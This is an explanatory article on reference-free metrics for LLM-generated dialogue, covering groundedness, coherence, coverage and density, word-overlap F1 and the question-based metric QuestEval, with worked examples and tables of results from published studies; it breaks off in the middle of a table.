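# Automatic metrics for LLM-generated dialogue without human references: groundedness, coherence and factual consistency

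## What it means to score a dialogue without a model answer

A dialogue system is a program that holds a conversation with a person. Most current ones run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that writes text piece by piece and can also write both sides of a conversation. Having people read and rate the dialogue is still the most trusted way to judge its quality. That is slow and costs money, so researchers have built automatic metrics, which are programs that take a piece of dialogue and return a score.

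Older metrics score a reply by how closely it resembles a reference, which is a model answer that a human wrote for the same point in the conversation. Reference-free metrics instead use the reply (the dialogue turn to score), the history (the turns before it) and, if there is one, the source (the document, passage or persona text that the reply should be based on). Papers also call the source "knowledge" or "evidence".

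Suppose the source is one sentence about a museum: "The museum opened in 1931 and moved to its present building in 1974." A visitor asks a chatbot, "How long has it been in this building?" The chatbot might answer in any of these ways:

- Reply A: "The museum opened in 1974 and moved to its present building in 1931." This swaps the two dates in the source and keeps every other word.
- Reply B: "It has been at its current site since 1974."
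- Reply C: "I'm not sure, but it's a lovely place."

Reply B is the one the visitor needs.

### Why references fail for dialogue

Whether a reference-based metric picks out Reply B depends on how the reference happens to be worded. If the reference is "Just over fifty years", none of the three replies shares a word with it. If it is "The museum moved to its present building in 1974", the incorrect Reply A contains all nine of its words, while the correct Reply B contains only "its" and "1974".

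*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with no factual error. One speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down ("Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active"), while the system's reply accepts it and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but the system's reply gets zero on BLEU, a metric from machine translation that counts the short word sequences a text shares with a reference.

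To measure how much this matters, they had volunteers rate 100 replies from Twitter conversations and 100 from technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, on a scale of 1 to 5. On Twitter, the best overlap score had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly. Ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain the weak results.

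The systems in that experiment are long obsolete, but the result has held up. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, re-examined LAPDOG, a chatbot that retrieves short stories to add detail to a persona. Across three overlap scores and four raters (two people and two LLMs), average correlations with quality ratings ranged from about -0.01 to 0.19. The two people agreed with each other at 0.44. The sample was only 20 dialogues, so the exact figures deserve little weight. A constructed example in the same paper shows more clearly why the correlations are low. Changing "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year" to "No, I love going to Disney World every year" still gives a BLEU score of 89 out of 100, while a natural paraphrase of a similar reference scores 3.

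Overlap with a reference is sometimes useful. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) ran 23 metrics on 10 datasets in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*. On one set of replies from fairly simple models, METEOR, an overlap score that also credits synonyms, reached 0.39, close to the 0.42 of the best reference-free metric. On another set from stronger models, METEOR fell to 0.18, while the best reference-free metric reached 0.57. They attribute this to overlap catching replies full of irrelevant words, which weak systems often produce. If they are right, overlap becomes less useful as systems improve.

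Writing more references would help in principle, but Yeh and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect enough to cover the range of good replies.

### The score as a function

A reference-free metric is a function F(h, s, r) that takes a history h, a source s and a reply r and returns a number. Yeh and colleagues count a metric as reference-free if its inputs do not include the human-written answer. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) uses the notation F(x, y), where y is the output and x is everything else. Keeping history and source separate is helpful because many metrics use only one of them. Checking Reply B against the museum sentence requires s, r and enough of h to establish that "it" means the museum. Checking that the reply answers the question requires h and r. A fluency score may need only r.

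Without a reference, a metric needs another standard of quality. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) groups metrics by what they use as a proxy for quality. Some metrics learn to predict human ratings. Others learn from artificial labels, for instance by treating human-written text as good and a damaged copy of it as bad. A large group measures how well the output corresponds to its input. Such a metric may answer the same question from both texts and compare the answers, or test whether one text entails the other, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Finally, a metric can use a second language model, either by measuring the probability it assigns to the reply or by prompting it to grade the reply as an "LLM judge".

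Ito and colleagues note that many reference-free metrics need human ratings or other training data, so the work shifts from writing references to building the metric. Flaws in a metric's proxy also affect its scores. A question-based score, for example, depends on good questions and on a model that answers them correctly.

### Groundedness, truth, coherence and general quality

A reply is grounded if the source supports everything it asserts. Groundedness is also called attribution or faithfulness. Reply B is grounded, although "current site" is not the source's wording, and Reply A is not. Reply C is hard to grade because nothing in the source supports "lovely". A strict grader would mark the reply as ungrounded, while a lenient one would say that an opinion doesn't need support from the source. Factual consistency is the closely related question of whether the facts stated in a text agree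 with its source.

Neither term means that a reply is true. In "It has been here since 1974, the year Richard Nixon resigned", the part about Nixon is true but ungrounded, because the museum sentence does not mention him. If the source contained a misprint and the museum had moved in 1976, Reply B would be grounded but false. A metric that compares the reply only with the source cannot detect the error.

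A reply is coherent if it follows sensibly from the dialogue history. "The museum opened in 1931" is grounded, but it does not answer the visitor's question. Zhang and Traum found a real case with LAPDOG, which had been given the persona of a recluse who is building a robot double. In a conversation about working as an electrician, it replied, "I'm a recluse and I build robots." The persona text supports this statement fairly well, but the statement has no visible connection to what came before.

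Coherence can also be a property of a whole dialogue. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of programming assistants that have to question a simulated user, separates local coherence (each turn follows from the preceding messages) from global coherence (the turns together move the conversation towards solving the user's task). An assistant could ask ten sensible questions without getting any closer to solving the task.

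The last property is general quality, which covers interest, tone and whatever else makes people prefer one reply to another. "1974" and "Since 1974, after 43 years elsewhere" are both grounded and both answer the visitor, but most people would probably find the second more interesting. Reply C is pleasant but uninformative, so its rating would depend heavily on what the raters were looking for. A groundedness metric may therefore measure groundedness well even if it agrees poorly with ratings of overall quality.

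### How researchers test a metric

The usual test takes a set of replies that people have rated, runs the metric on the same replies and measures how well the two sets of numbers agree. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation comes to a straight line. For metric scores xᵢ and human ratings yᵢ with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

and runs from -1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of raw scores, so it registers any relation in which one number rises with the other. Each has a known weakness, which *GreekBarBench* (2025) takes from work on machine translation: outliers can distort Pearson, and Spearman ignores the size of ranking errors. A third coefficient, Kendall's tau, compares how many pairs of items the two rankings put in the same order with how many they reverse.

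Groundedness is often a yes-or-no label, and then plain accuracy is misleading. If 90 of 100 replies are grounded, a metric that labels every reply "grounded" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the share of grounded replies that a metric passes and the share of ungrounded replies that it catches. That metric gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. For labels and grades, researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

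Evaluators also choose whether to correlate scores for single replies (example-level agreement) or average scores for each dialogue system, which tests agreement on which system is better on average (system-level agreement). In the invented figures below, three systems each answer the same three questions.

| System | Human ratings | Human mean | Metric scores | Metric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
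| X | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 |
| Z | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 |

The system means match exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1. When all nine replies are pooled, both the Pearson and Spearman correlations are 0. Within any one system the correlation is -1, because the metric gives its top score to the reply that people liked least. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish four ways to group scores: pooling all replies, comparing replies within each system, comparing system means, and comparing systems question by question (which also gives 1 here). They combined these groupings with three correlation coefficients and applied the twelve resulting measures to 32 metrics. On a standard set of rated summaries, no two measures ranked the metrics the same way. A reported correlation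 of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the scores were grouped.

A metric can also agree closely with people on single replies and still rank systems wrongly. Suppose people rate two systems at 3.2 and 3.0 on average, and a metric reproduces every rating but adds half a point to each reply from the weaker system. If the ratings spread over the whole scale, the correlation over single replies stays close to 1, but the metric ranks the weaker system first. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a judge's ability to rank systems depends on how its errors are spread across them as well as on how many it makes. Averaging over many replies removes random error but leaves a consistent bias in place.

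Yeh and colleagues report correlations at both levels for QuestEval, a question-answering metric. On Topical-Chat, a set of conversations around given facts, its Spearman correlation was 0.338 for single replies and 1.000 for systems, but there were only five systems to rank. Another of their datasets had only two systems, so the system-level correlation could hardly be anything but 1 or -1, and QuestEval got -1.

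More recent work has larger samples. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, an LLM judge of coherence agreed only moderately with people on single dialogues (kappa 0.51), but it correctly ordered 84.3% of the 51 system pairs that human ratings clearly separated. Results were weaker in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, where Han and Kim (2026) ran five LLM judges on 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. The median kappa with those votes was 0.22. Kendall's tau between the judges' rankings of nine systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67, below the 0.8 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the threshold for a stable ranking. A judge that agrees weakly with people on single items may therefore rank systems well or badly, and only a comparison with human data can show which.

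The choice of test material also affects how good a metric looks. Durmus and colleagues imagine a test set in which every reply is either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense, so a simple grammar checker would do extremely well. Their results suggest that something similar happens in practice with metrics that partly track word overlap. At the system level, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding more systems of varied quality can inflate the correlation even when a judge has difficulty separating the best ones.

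### What the scores are for

The most familiar use of these metrics is comparing systems, such as when a developer wants to know which of two chatbot versions is better. This requires a metric to agree with human judgements of whole systems, so one that is noisy on single replies may be good enough, as long as its errors do not favour one version.

Filtering demands more of a metric than ranking systems does, because the score determines whether each individual item is used. A developer who generates thousands of dialogues as training data may want to discard the bad ones, or a chatbot may draft several replies and send only the best. The metric in the table above ranks the three systems perfectly, but using it to pick system Z's best reply would select the worst one. Filtering also exposes weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Ito and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Bane and colleagues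 in which a reference-free translation metric was good at detecting word-order errors but not mismatched numbers, which is the kind of error in Reply A.

The score can also serve as a training signal in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs and shifts towards the kind that scores well. Reference-based metrics fit this poorly because the model keeps producing new dialogue that has no reference. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses automatic consistency scores to train models that play a person over many turns. The scores were first checked against human ratings of dialogue snippets, from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent), with 4 and above counting as consistent. Training changes the dialogue a model writes, so the agreement between scores and human ratings needs checking again on the trained model's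 output.

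## Measuring word overlap with the source by coverage and density

The simplest way to check a reply against its source is to measure how much of its wording comes from the source. *NEWSROOM* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) introduced two such measures, coverage and density, to study how news publishers summarise their own articles. Dialogue researchers now use both, treating the reply as the summary and the source as the article.

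### Finding the copied fragments

Coverage and density both use a list of copied fragments, which are runs of one or more words that the reply shares with the source. The procedure works through the reply from left to right. At each word, it finds the longest run starting there that also occurs in the source, records it as a fragment and continues from the word after it. If the word does not occur in the source, the procedure counts it as new and moves to the next word. Each search covers the whole source, so fragments can come from any part of it in any order.

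With |f| for the number of words in a fragment and |r| for the number of words in the reply, the scores are

coverage = (1/|r|) · Σ |f|

density = (1/|r|) · Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the reply's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the average length of the copied fragment to which each word belongs, with words outside these fragments counting as zero. Each of the |f| words in a fragment adds |f| to the total, so the fragment adds |f|². Grusky and colleagues give the example of a 10-word text with copied fragments of 3 and 4 words, which has a coverage of (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5.

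In the museum example, Reply A breaks into "The museum opened in", "1974", "and moved to its present building in" and "1931". Reply B shares only "its" and "1974" with the source, and Reply C shares nothing.

| Reply | Fragment lengths | Words | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dates swapped) | 4, 1, 7, 1 | 13 | 1.00 | 5.15 |
| B (correct) | 1, 1 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| C (evasive) | none | 8 | 0 | 0 |

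The wrong reply scores higher on both measures. Grusky and colleagues note that a text can have high coverage even if it rearranges an article's words to express ideas the article does not contain. Density does respond to rearrangement, since an exact copy of the museum sentence would score 13 and Reply A scores 5.15. But Reply A's density is still 23 times that of the correct paraphrase.

The same thing happens with real systems. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) shows a conversation in which a user asks whether George Foreman invented the grill named after him. The source credits the concept to Michael Boehm of Batavia, Illinois. One system answers, "Yes, the concept was created by Michael Boehm of Batavia, Illinois." The "yes" is wrong, but every other word comes from the source, so the answer has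 a coverage of 0.91 and a density of 6.2. The paper's suggested alternative, "No, it was Michael Boehm", has a coverage of 0.6 and a density of 1.

### Reply length and tokenisation

Coverage can't exceed 1, but the density of a wholly copied reply equals its length. "The museum opened in 1931" is an accurate copy, yet its density of 5 is slightly below Reply A's. The one-word answer "1974" has a density of 1. Comparing two systems by density therefore partly compares the length of their replies. *SummQA at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (2023), which used GPT-4 to summarise medical conversations, suggests short outputs as a reason for its low overlap scores on one task. Overlap was better on its other task, and the paper suggests this was because the conversations were longer and offered more words to match. Common words such as "it", "has" and "been" will appear in a long source whether or not the source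 supports the reply.

Density also depends on where an error falls. If a reply copies the museum sentence but gives 1931 for both dates, the fragments are 12 words and 1 word long, and density is 11.2. A similar error in the middle of the sentence would split the long fragment in two and lower density much more.

Coverage and density also depend on tokenisation, the way a program splits text into units before counting. If the full stop counts as a unit, Reply B ends in a two-unit fragment, "1974" plus the stop, and its density more than doubles to 0.50. If the program deletes apostrophes, "it's" in Reply C becomes "its" and matches the source. Language models usually split text into pieces smaller than words. If every word became two pieces, coverage would stay the same and every density would double. Published densities are comparable only when the tokenisation is the same.

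### From describing summaries to grading dialogue

Grusky and colleagues collected 1.3 million summaries from 38 publishers and used density to divide them into three groups: extractive (reusing the article's wording), abstractive (putting it in new words) and mixed. They did not propose density as a test of accuracy.

The step from there to groundedness is easy to understand. A system that copies has fewer chances to invent, so summaries with more overlap are more likely to be faithful. Durmus and colleagues make that point, but they call overlap a spurious measure because it can't separate faithful from unfaithful texts that copy equally. Others have used it as the measure itself. Macina, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Book2Dial*, generated conversations between a teacher and a student from textbooks and reported density and coverage under the heading "Groundedness". They also had people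 rate the dialogues from three of their methods:

| Method | Density | Coverage | Human groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher copies textbook sentences | 22.62 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Teacher picks answers out of the text | 11.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 plays both roles | 2.50 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

Density differs ninefold between the sets, although the raters saw practically no difference in groundedness. The highest density probably reflects little more than the length of the textbook's sentences, since the answers in that set average about 20 tokens. The human sample was small, with four annotators rating 12 dialogues each, but they would likely have noticed a ninefold gap in groundedness.

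Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) treat low density as desirable in *FaithDial*. They started from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of chats in which one person could consult Wikipedia passages, and paid workers to rewrite the unsupported replies. The workers had to paraphrase the passage without copying segments of it. Human checks found 94.4% of the resulting replies faithful, against 20.9% in the original collection. Coverage was similar in both, but density was often high in the original and always low in the rewritten version, so using density as a groundedness score would have favored the less faithful original.

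Recent papers still interpret coverage and density in both ways. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) treats both as measures of expressiveness, where high coverage means that a reply uses more of the source and low density means that it does so naturally and creatively. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead use copying as an "operational proxy" for faithfulness. They draw on 839 questions, each answered by six models, with annotations that mark unsupported content word by word. Models that copied more had fewer unsupported words, but this pattern across six models doesn't show whether the more heavily copied of two replies is better grounded. When they build training data, they also filter for fluency, relevance to the question and the verdicts of two trained faithfulness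 checkers.

### Word-level F1 between reply and source

A related score ignores fragments and compares the two texts as bags of words. Precision is the share of the reply's words that occur in the source, recall is the share of the source's words that occur in the reply, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Reply A uses exactly the words of the source, so its F1 is 1. Reply B has a precision of 2/9, a recall of 2/13 and an F1 of 0.18. Recall also falls when a reply leaves out words from the source, so the answer "1974" has an F1 of only 0.14 despite a precision of 1.

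In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) call this score Knowledge F1 and compute it against the passage that a human speaker used at the same point. A reply that recites the passage scores 100 by definition. The human replies averaged 35.9 on Wizard of Wikipedia and 5.2 on a collection of chats about films. A model that received the right Wikipedia passage scored 61.2, so it stuck to the wording much more closely than people do. Above the human level, a higher score is not obviously better.

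Still, Knowledge F1 reflected a drop in factual accuracy that comparison with a reference missed. When Shuster and colleagues had one of their models retrieve 25 documents instead of 5, its F1 against the human replies rose but its Knowledge F1 fell. The fall matched the judgments of human raters, who found factual errors in 21.5% of replies, up from 17.0%.

Word overlap with the source can also rank a less faithful model higher. Dziri and colleagues trained one model on the original Wizard of Wikipedia and another on their rewritten version, both using a method that teaches a model to tell faithful replies from unfaithful ones. The model trained on the original data had a higher F1 with the source (65.2 against 55.8), but raters found unsupported content in 44.2% of its replies, against 19.9% for the other model.

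Common words are part of the problem, because "the" and "in" match almost any text. Shuster and colleagues tried counting only the less frequent words, but they did this for overlap with the human reply, not the source. Applying it to the source would drop "its" from Reply B and keep "1974", but it would not help with Reply A.

### Precision, objective voice and entailment

Rashkin and colleagues wanted a system that passes on what a document states and adds nothing of its own. They estimated this with three measures:

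- Lexical precision is the precision just defined. Since single words count as fragments, it is practically the same number as coverage, apart from the treatment of repeated words.
- Objective voice is a yes-or-no check for first-person singular pronouns, meant to catch invented experiences such as "I love dogs, too!"
- Entailment is the verdict of a trained classifier on whether the source entails the reply. They merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single negative label.

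They acknowledge that lexical precision can miss a reversal of meaning, for instance when a reply copies a sentence but drops the word "not". Objective voice flags Reply C for "I'm", which seems right for an evasive answer, but it would also flag an honest "I don't know". Dziri and colleagues told their workers to write that kind of admission when the source lacked the answer.

Three people rated each reply from 1 to 5 on four qualities, with 100 replies from each of six systems. The Pearson correlations between these ratings and the automatic measures were as follows.

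| Measure | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical precision | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Lexical recall | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entailment | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.01 | -0.04 |
| No first person | 0.53 | 0.80 | -0.03 | 0.02 |

Surprisingly, a word count tracks faithfulness better than a classifier trained to judge meaning, and the data probably explain much of this. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 44% of the human replies used for training are in the first person, and models trained on them learn to add opinions and made-up experiences. Those additions bring in words that the source lacks, which precision detects. Swapped dates would have been harder for it to detect. The systems also differed widely in quality, with average faithfulness from 2.48 to 4.64, which can inflate a correlation. The near-zero correlations for fluency mean little, because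 every system averaged 4.99 or 5.00. The near-zero correlations for relevance matter more, because they show that none of these measures helps to tell whether a reply fits the conversation.

Later models give fewer unsupported answers for a word-overlap measure to detect. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) tested lexical precision, under the name K-Precision, on 600 answers from four models. Raters judged 85.3% of the answers fully supported by the source. Of the automatic scores, those from GPT-4 used as a judge correlated best with the raters' judgements.

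Rashkin and colleagues also used their measures to steer a model. During training, they put control codes before each example to mark whether the human reply was in the first person, whether its lexical precision was in the top, middle or bottom third, and whether the classifier labeled it as entailed. The model learned which style went with each code. When it generated replies, they always set the codes to no first person, high precision and entailed.

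With T5, a language model from 2020, the codes raised average lexical precision from 64% to 84%. A system steered by a measure will do well on it, so the researchers relied on the human ratings instead. Faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64, while relevance fell from 4.84 to 4.66. Dziri and colleagues found a larger trade-off when they trained T5 with the same codes on Wizard of Wikipedia. The share of unsupported replies fell from 55.8% to 44.2%, but the rating for cooperativeness, which includes fitting the previous turn, dropped from 2.97 to 1.97 on a four-point scale.

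### Where overlap is still useful

Coverage and density still work well for their original purpose, which is to describe how much of a text's wording comes from its source. *DESCGEN* (2021), a collection of short descriptions of people and things, has high coverage and low density, which means its writers borrowed words but seldom whole phrases. *TrueTeacher* (2023) multiplies the two numbers to show how far generated summaries depart from their articles' wording. The amount of copying in a data set affects how results on it should be interpreted. A program that returns an article's first three sentences scored 53 out of 100 for word overlap with the human summary on the extractive part of Grusky and colleagues' collection, but only 14 on the abstractive part.

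Overlap can also serve as a baseline. It takes very little compute and needs no trained model, and Durmus and colleagues found that density can match or beat metrics trained to detect unfaithful text. If a new groundedness metric agrees with raters no better than density does on the same replies, the comparison gives no reason to prefer it. A test set should also include pairs like Replies A and B, in which the reply that copies more from the source is less supported by it.

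## How QuestEval scores a text by asking questions

Word overlap favours Reply A because it ignores which date goes with which event. But if we ask when the museum opened, the answer is 1931 according to the source and 1974 according to Reply A. Question-based metrics automate this check with two models, one that writes questions and one that answers them from a given text. If a reply agrees with its source, both texts should give the same answer to the same question.

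QuestEval, from 2021, is a metric of this kind. Its designers built it for summaries, and other researchers have since applied it to dialogue.

### Questions from the summary or from the source

The first automatic versions took their questions from a human reference summary. Later ones need only the source and the summary. *SummaQA*, from 2019, makes its questions by hiding part of a source sentence, then tests whether a model can supply the missing part from the summary. This is a form of recall, because it measures how much of the source the summary includes.

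QAGS (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) and FEQA (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) instead generate questions from the summary and answer them from the source. This measures a form of precision, which is how much of the summary's content the source supports. A summary that copies one sentence of a long article should do well on QAGS and FEQA and badly on SummaQA.

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, run the test in both directions and combine the results.

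### Writing and answering the questions

QuestEval starts by picking out every noun and named entity (such as a person, place or date) in a text as a possible answer. The first model then writes a question for each answer. Given "1974" in the museum sentence, it might write "When did the museum move to its present building?"

The second model then answers each question using the text the question came from. If its answer differs from the intended one, QuestEval discards the question as badly worded or too hard for the model. The model then answers the remaining questions using the other text. This time it may also return "unanswerable", since a summary often leaves out the answer.

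Both models are versions of T5-base, a small language model by current standards. Scialom and colleagues trained them on SQuAD 2.0, a collection of human-written questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Some of these questions have no answer in the paragraph but were written to look answerable. In QuestEval, unanswerable questions are more often about things the text never mentions, so the researchers added training examples that pair a question with an unrelated paragraph.

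Picking only nouns and names leaves out some information. In *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020) measured this loss by writing 801 questions by hand for 20 human summaries. Questions about noun phrases covered 91% of the facts annotators marked in the summaries, and questions about names alone covered 57%. Questions about noun phrases can still miss details inside a phrase. For "A Turkish novelist was arrested", the question asks who was arrested but not what the novelist's nationality is.

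### Precision, recall and the combined score

Let Q(t) be the questions that survive filtering for a text t, each paired with its expected answer a. Let A(t, q) be the model's answer to question q from text t. For a source s and a reply (or summary) r,

precision = (1/|Q(r)|) · Σ F1(A(s, q), a), summed over the pairs (q, a) in Q(r)

F1 is the same word-overlap score as before, now applied to two short answers.

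Recall uses the questions from the source:

recall = Σ W(q, s) · (1 − U(q, r)) / Σ W(q, s), summed over the questions q in Q(s)

W(q, s) is the weight of a question, and U(q, r) is the probability that the model assigns to "unanswerable" when it reads r. The final score is the harmonic mean:

QuestEval = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Recall leaves out F1 because a correct answer can use different words. For example, "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" name the same organisation, but their F1 is 0. Without F1, however, recall counts a question as answered even if the answer is wrong. Scialom and colleagues give the example of an article about a guard who slipped at Buckingham Palace, from which QuestEval generates the question "Where was the Changing of the Guard held?" One summary puts the event at St James's Palace. The recall formula gives this summary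 full credit for the question, so only precision can penalise the mistake.

To work through the museum example by hand, suppose QuestEval generates four equally weighted questions from the source: what opened in 1931, when the museum opened, where it moved in 1974 and when it moved. Suppose also that the answering model correctly identifies "it" in Reply B as the museum.

| Reply | Precision | Recall | QuestEval |
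|---|---|---|---|
| A (dates swapped) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| C (evasive) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reply A gets some recall because it contains answers to both "when" questions, although they are wrong. Its precision is 0 because the source contradicts both of the reply's dates and has no answer to "What opened in 1974?" or "Where did the museum move in 1931?". A model might overlook the false dates in those questions, though, and answer anyway. Reply B gets a full score for the date. It loses some precision on "Where has it been since 1974?" because "its current site" and "its present building" share only the word "its".

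The result is much better than with coverage and density, which put Reply A far ahead of Reply B. But it depends on the answering model, and QuestEval still compares answers by word overlap.

### How the question weighter learns what matters

A summary can't include everything, so QuestEval gives more weight to questions about important facts. To learn which facts those are, Scialom and colleagues used news articles with human summaries. They generated questions from each article and tried to answer them from the human summary. If the summary contained an answer, they labeled the question important. They then trained a third T5 model to predict this label, and W(q, s) is the probability it assigns to a question being important.

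QuestEval therefore needs no reference to score a text, but training its weighter requires human summaries. The weighter learns what the editors of CNN and the Daily Mail chose to keep, which is only one standard of importance. Scialom and colleagues point out that the buyer and the seller in a contract may care about different parts of it, and that a user could train a different weighter for each purpose.

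On news summaries, the weights seem to distinguish important questions from unimportant ones. Human ratings of relevance had a correlation of 37.6 with the share of questions that were important and answered, and -33.5 with the share that were important but unanswered, on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was weak (-5.7) for unimportant questions that the summary answered.

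### Results on summaries

The main test used SummEval, in which three experts rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Scialom and colleagues compared QuestEval with several other metrics, including BERTScore, which compares a text with a reference using vectors that represent each word in context. The table gives Pearson correlations for single summaries, multiplied by 100. The average also includes coherence and fluency.

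| Metric | References | Consistency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 11 | 20.3 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| BERTScore | 1 | 8.7 | 17.9 | 11.8 |
| *SummaQA* | 0 | 8.3 | 26.2 | 9.9 |
| QAGS | 0 | 20.4 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| QuestEval, precision only | 0 | 46.5 | 22.2 | 28.4 |
| QuestEval, recall only | 0 | 30.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| QuestEval, equal weights | 0 | 43.7 | 37.5 | 33.1 |
| QuestEval, learned weights | 0 | 42.0 | 39.2 | 33.5 |

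QuestEval did better on average without references than BERTScore did with eleven. This was a large advance at the time, but with a correlation of 33.5, QuestEval's score for any single summary can still be far off.

Combining precision and recall improved the average because the ratings covered several kinds of quality. For factual consistency, precision alone did better than the full score (46.5 against 42.0), and it did so again on a second set of 239 summaries (32.7 against 29.0). There is little reason to include recall when checking only whether a text is grounded.

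Much of the improvement over QAGS must come from the models and filters. QuestEval's precision follows the same idea as QAGS, yet its correlation with consistency was more than twice as high. Scialom and colleagues attribute the gain to several implementation changes, including the extra unanswerable questions. The learned weights raised the average by only 0.4 over equal weights.

*TRUE* (2022), a later comparison of 12 metrics, tested QuestEval on the same 239 summaries using ROC AUC, the chance that a metric scores a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one. QuestEval got 56.3 out of 100, where random guessing gets 50. Although its correlation of 29.0 was much higher than BERTScore's 2.5, QuestEval was barely usable for sorting these summaries into consistent and inconsistent.

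### What changes when the text is a reply

A summary should convey the main points of its source, while a reply usually needs to convey only the one that somebody asked about. Suppose a passage gives rise to ten equally weighted questions, and a reply answers one of them with full support. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.1, so its score is

2 · 1 · 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.18

If the passage were longer and produced 50 questions, the same reply would score about 0.04. With the original ten questions, a rambling reply that answers five of them but has a precision of 0.5 would score 0.5, nearly three times as much as the short correct reply.

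Recall also doesn't depend on what the user wanted to know. In the museum example, the reply "The museum opened in 1931" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.67. Reply B, which answers the visitor's question, scores only 0.57. The weights could in principle correct this by giving all the weight to the visitor's question. But the weighter computes W from only the question and the source, without the dialogue history, and it was trained on news summaries, which don't show what a visitor would ask.

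The missing history is also a problem for precision. "1974" is a good answer to the visitor, but the question-writing model can write almost no questions from "1974" alone. Adding the history to the source helps with pronouns, but the model then writes questions from the earlier turns too, and the reply's recall score falls unless it repeats what the speakers have already said.

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) raise a similar objection in *QAFactEval*, a later question-based metric that did better than QuestEval on the SummaC benchmark of summaries. They think generating questions from the source may confuse factual consistency with relevance. For dialogue, *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* argues that Knowledge F1 is the wrong test when someone has asked for a specific piece of information, because it checks whether the reply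 and the passage are equivalent. The argument applies equally to QuestEval's full score. A stronger answering model would not help, because the penalty comes from the formula.

The obvious remedy is to use precision alone. This requires a separate check that the reply answers the user, because a system can keep its precision high by saying very little.

### When recall is wanted

Some dialogues are supposed to convey a whole document. A developer who turns a textbook chapter into practice conversations, for example, would want to know if half the chapter never comes up. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) describes a teacher chatbot that talks a student through a passage over three turns, and the paper measures how much of the passage the teacher's turns cover. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (2024) describes a similar measure for generated dialogues called Span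 Coverage, the proportion of a document that the dialogue covers.

For this purpose, it makes sense to measure recall over the whole dialogue. If ten replies each answer a different one of ten source questions, each reply scores 0.18 on its own, but the dialogue as a whole has a recall of 1. Averaging the replies' scores would hide that the dialogue answered all ten questions.

Even here, recall measures only whether the dialogue gives some answer to each question. A dialogue in which the teacher gets every date wrong could still have high recall, so precision is also needed.

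### How researchers have used QuestEval on generated dialogue

In *RHO (ρ)*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022) used QuestEval to test a system meant to reduce unsupported statements. Their dialogues came from OpenDialKG, where the source is a set of short facts such as "X-Men 2, directed by, Bryan Singer". They scored each reply against these facts and the dialogue history, and also asked people whether the replies were supported. The comparison systems used Neural Path Hunter (NPH), a method that corrects names in a finished reply.

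| System | QuestEval | Replies that people judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with NPH | 42.45 | 72.67% |
| BART with NPH | 43.56 | 75.00% |
| RHO without re-ranking | 46.03 | 80.67% |
| RHO | 46.41 | 81.67% |

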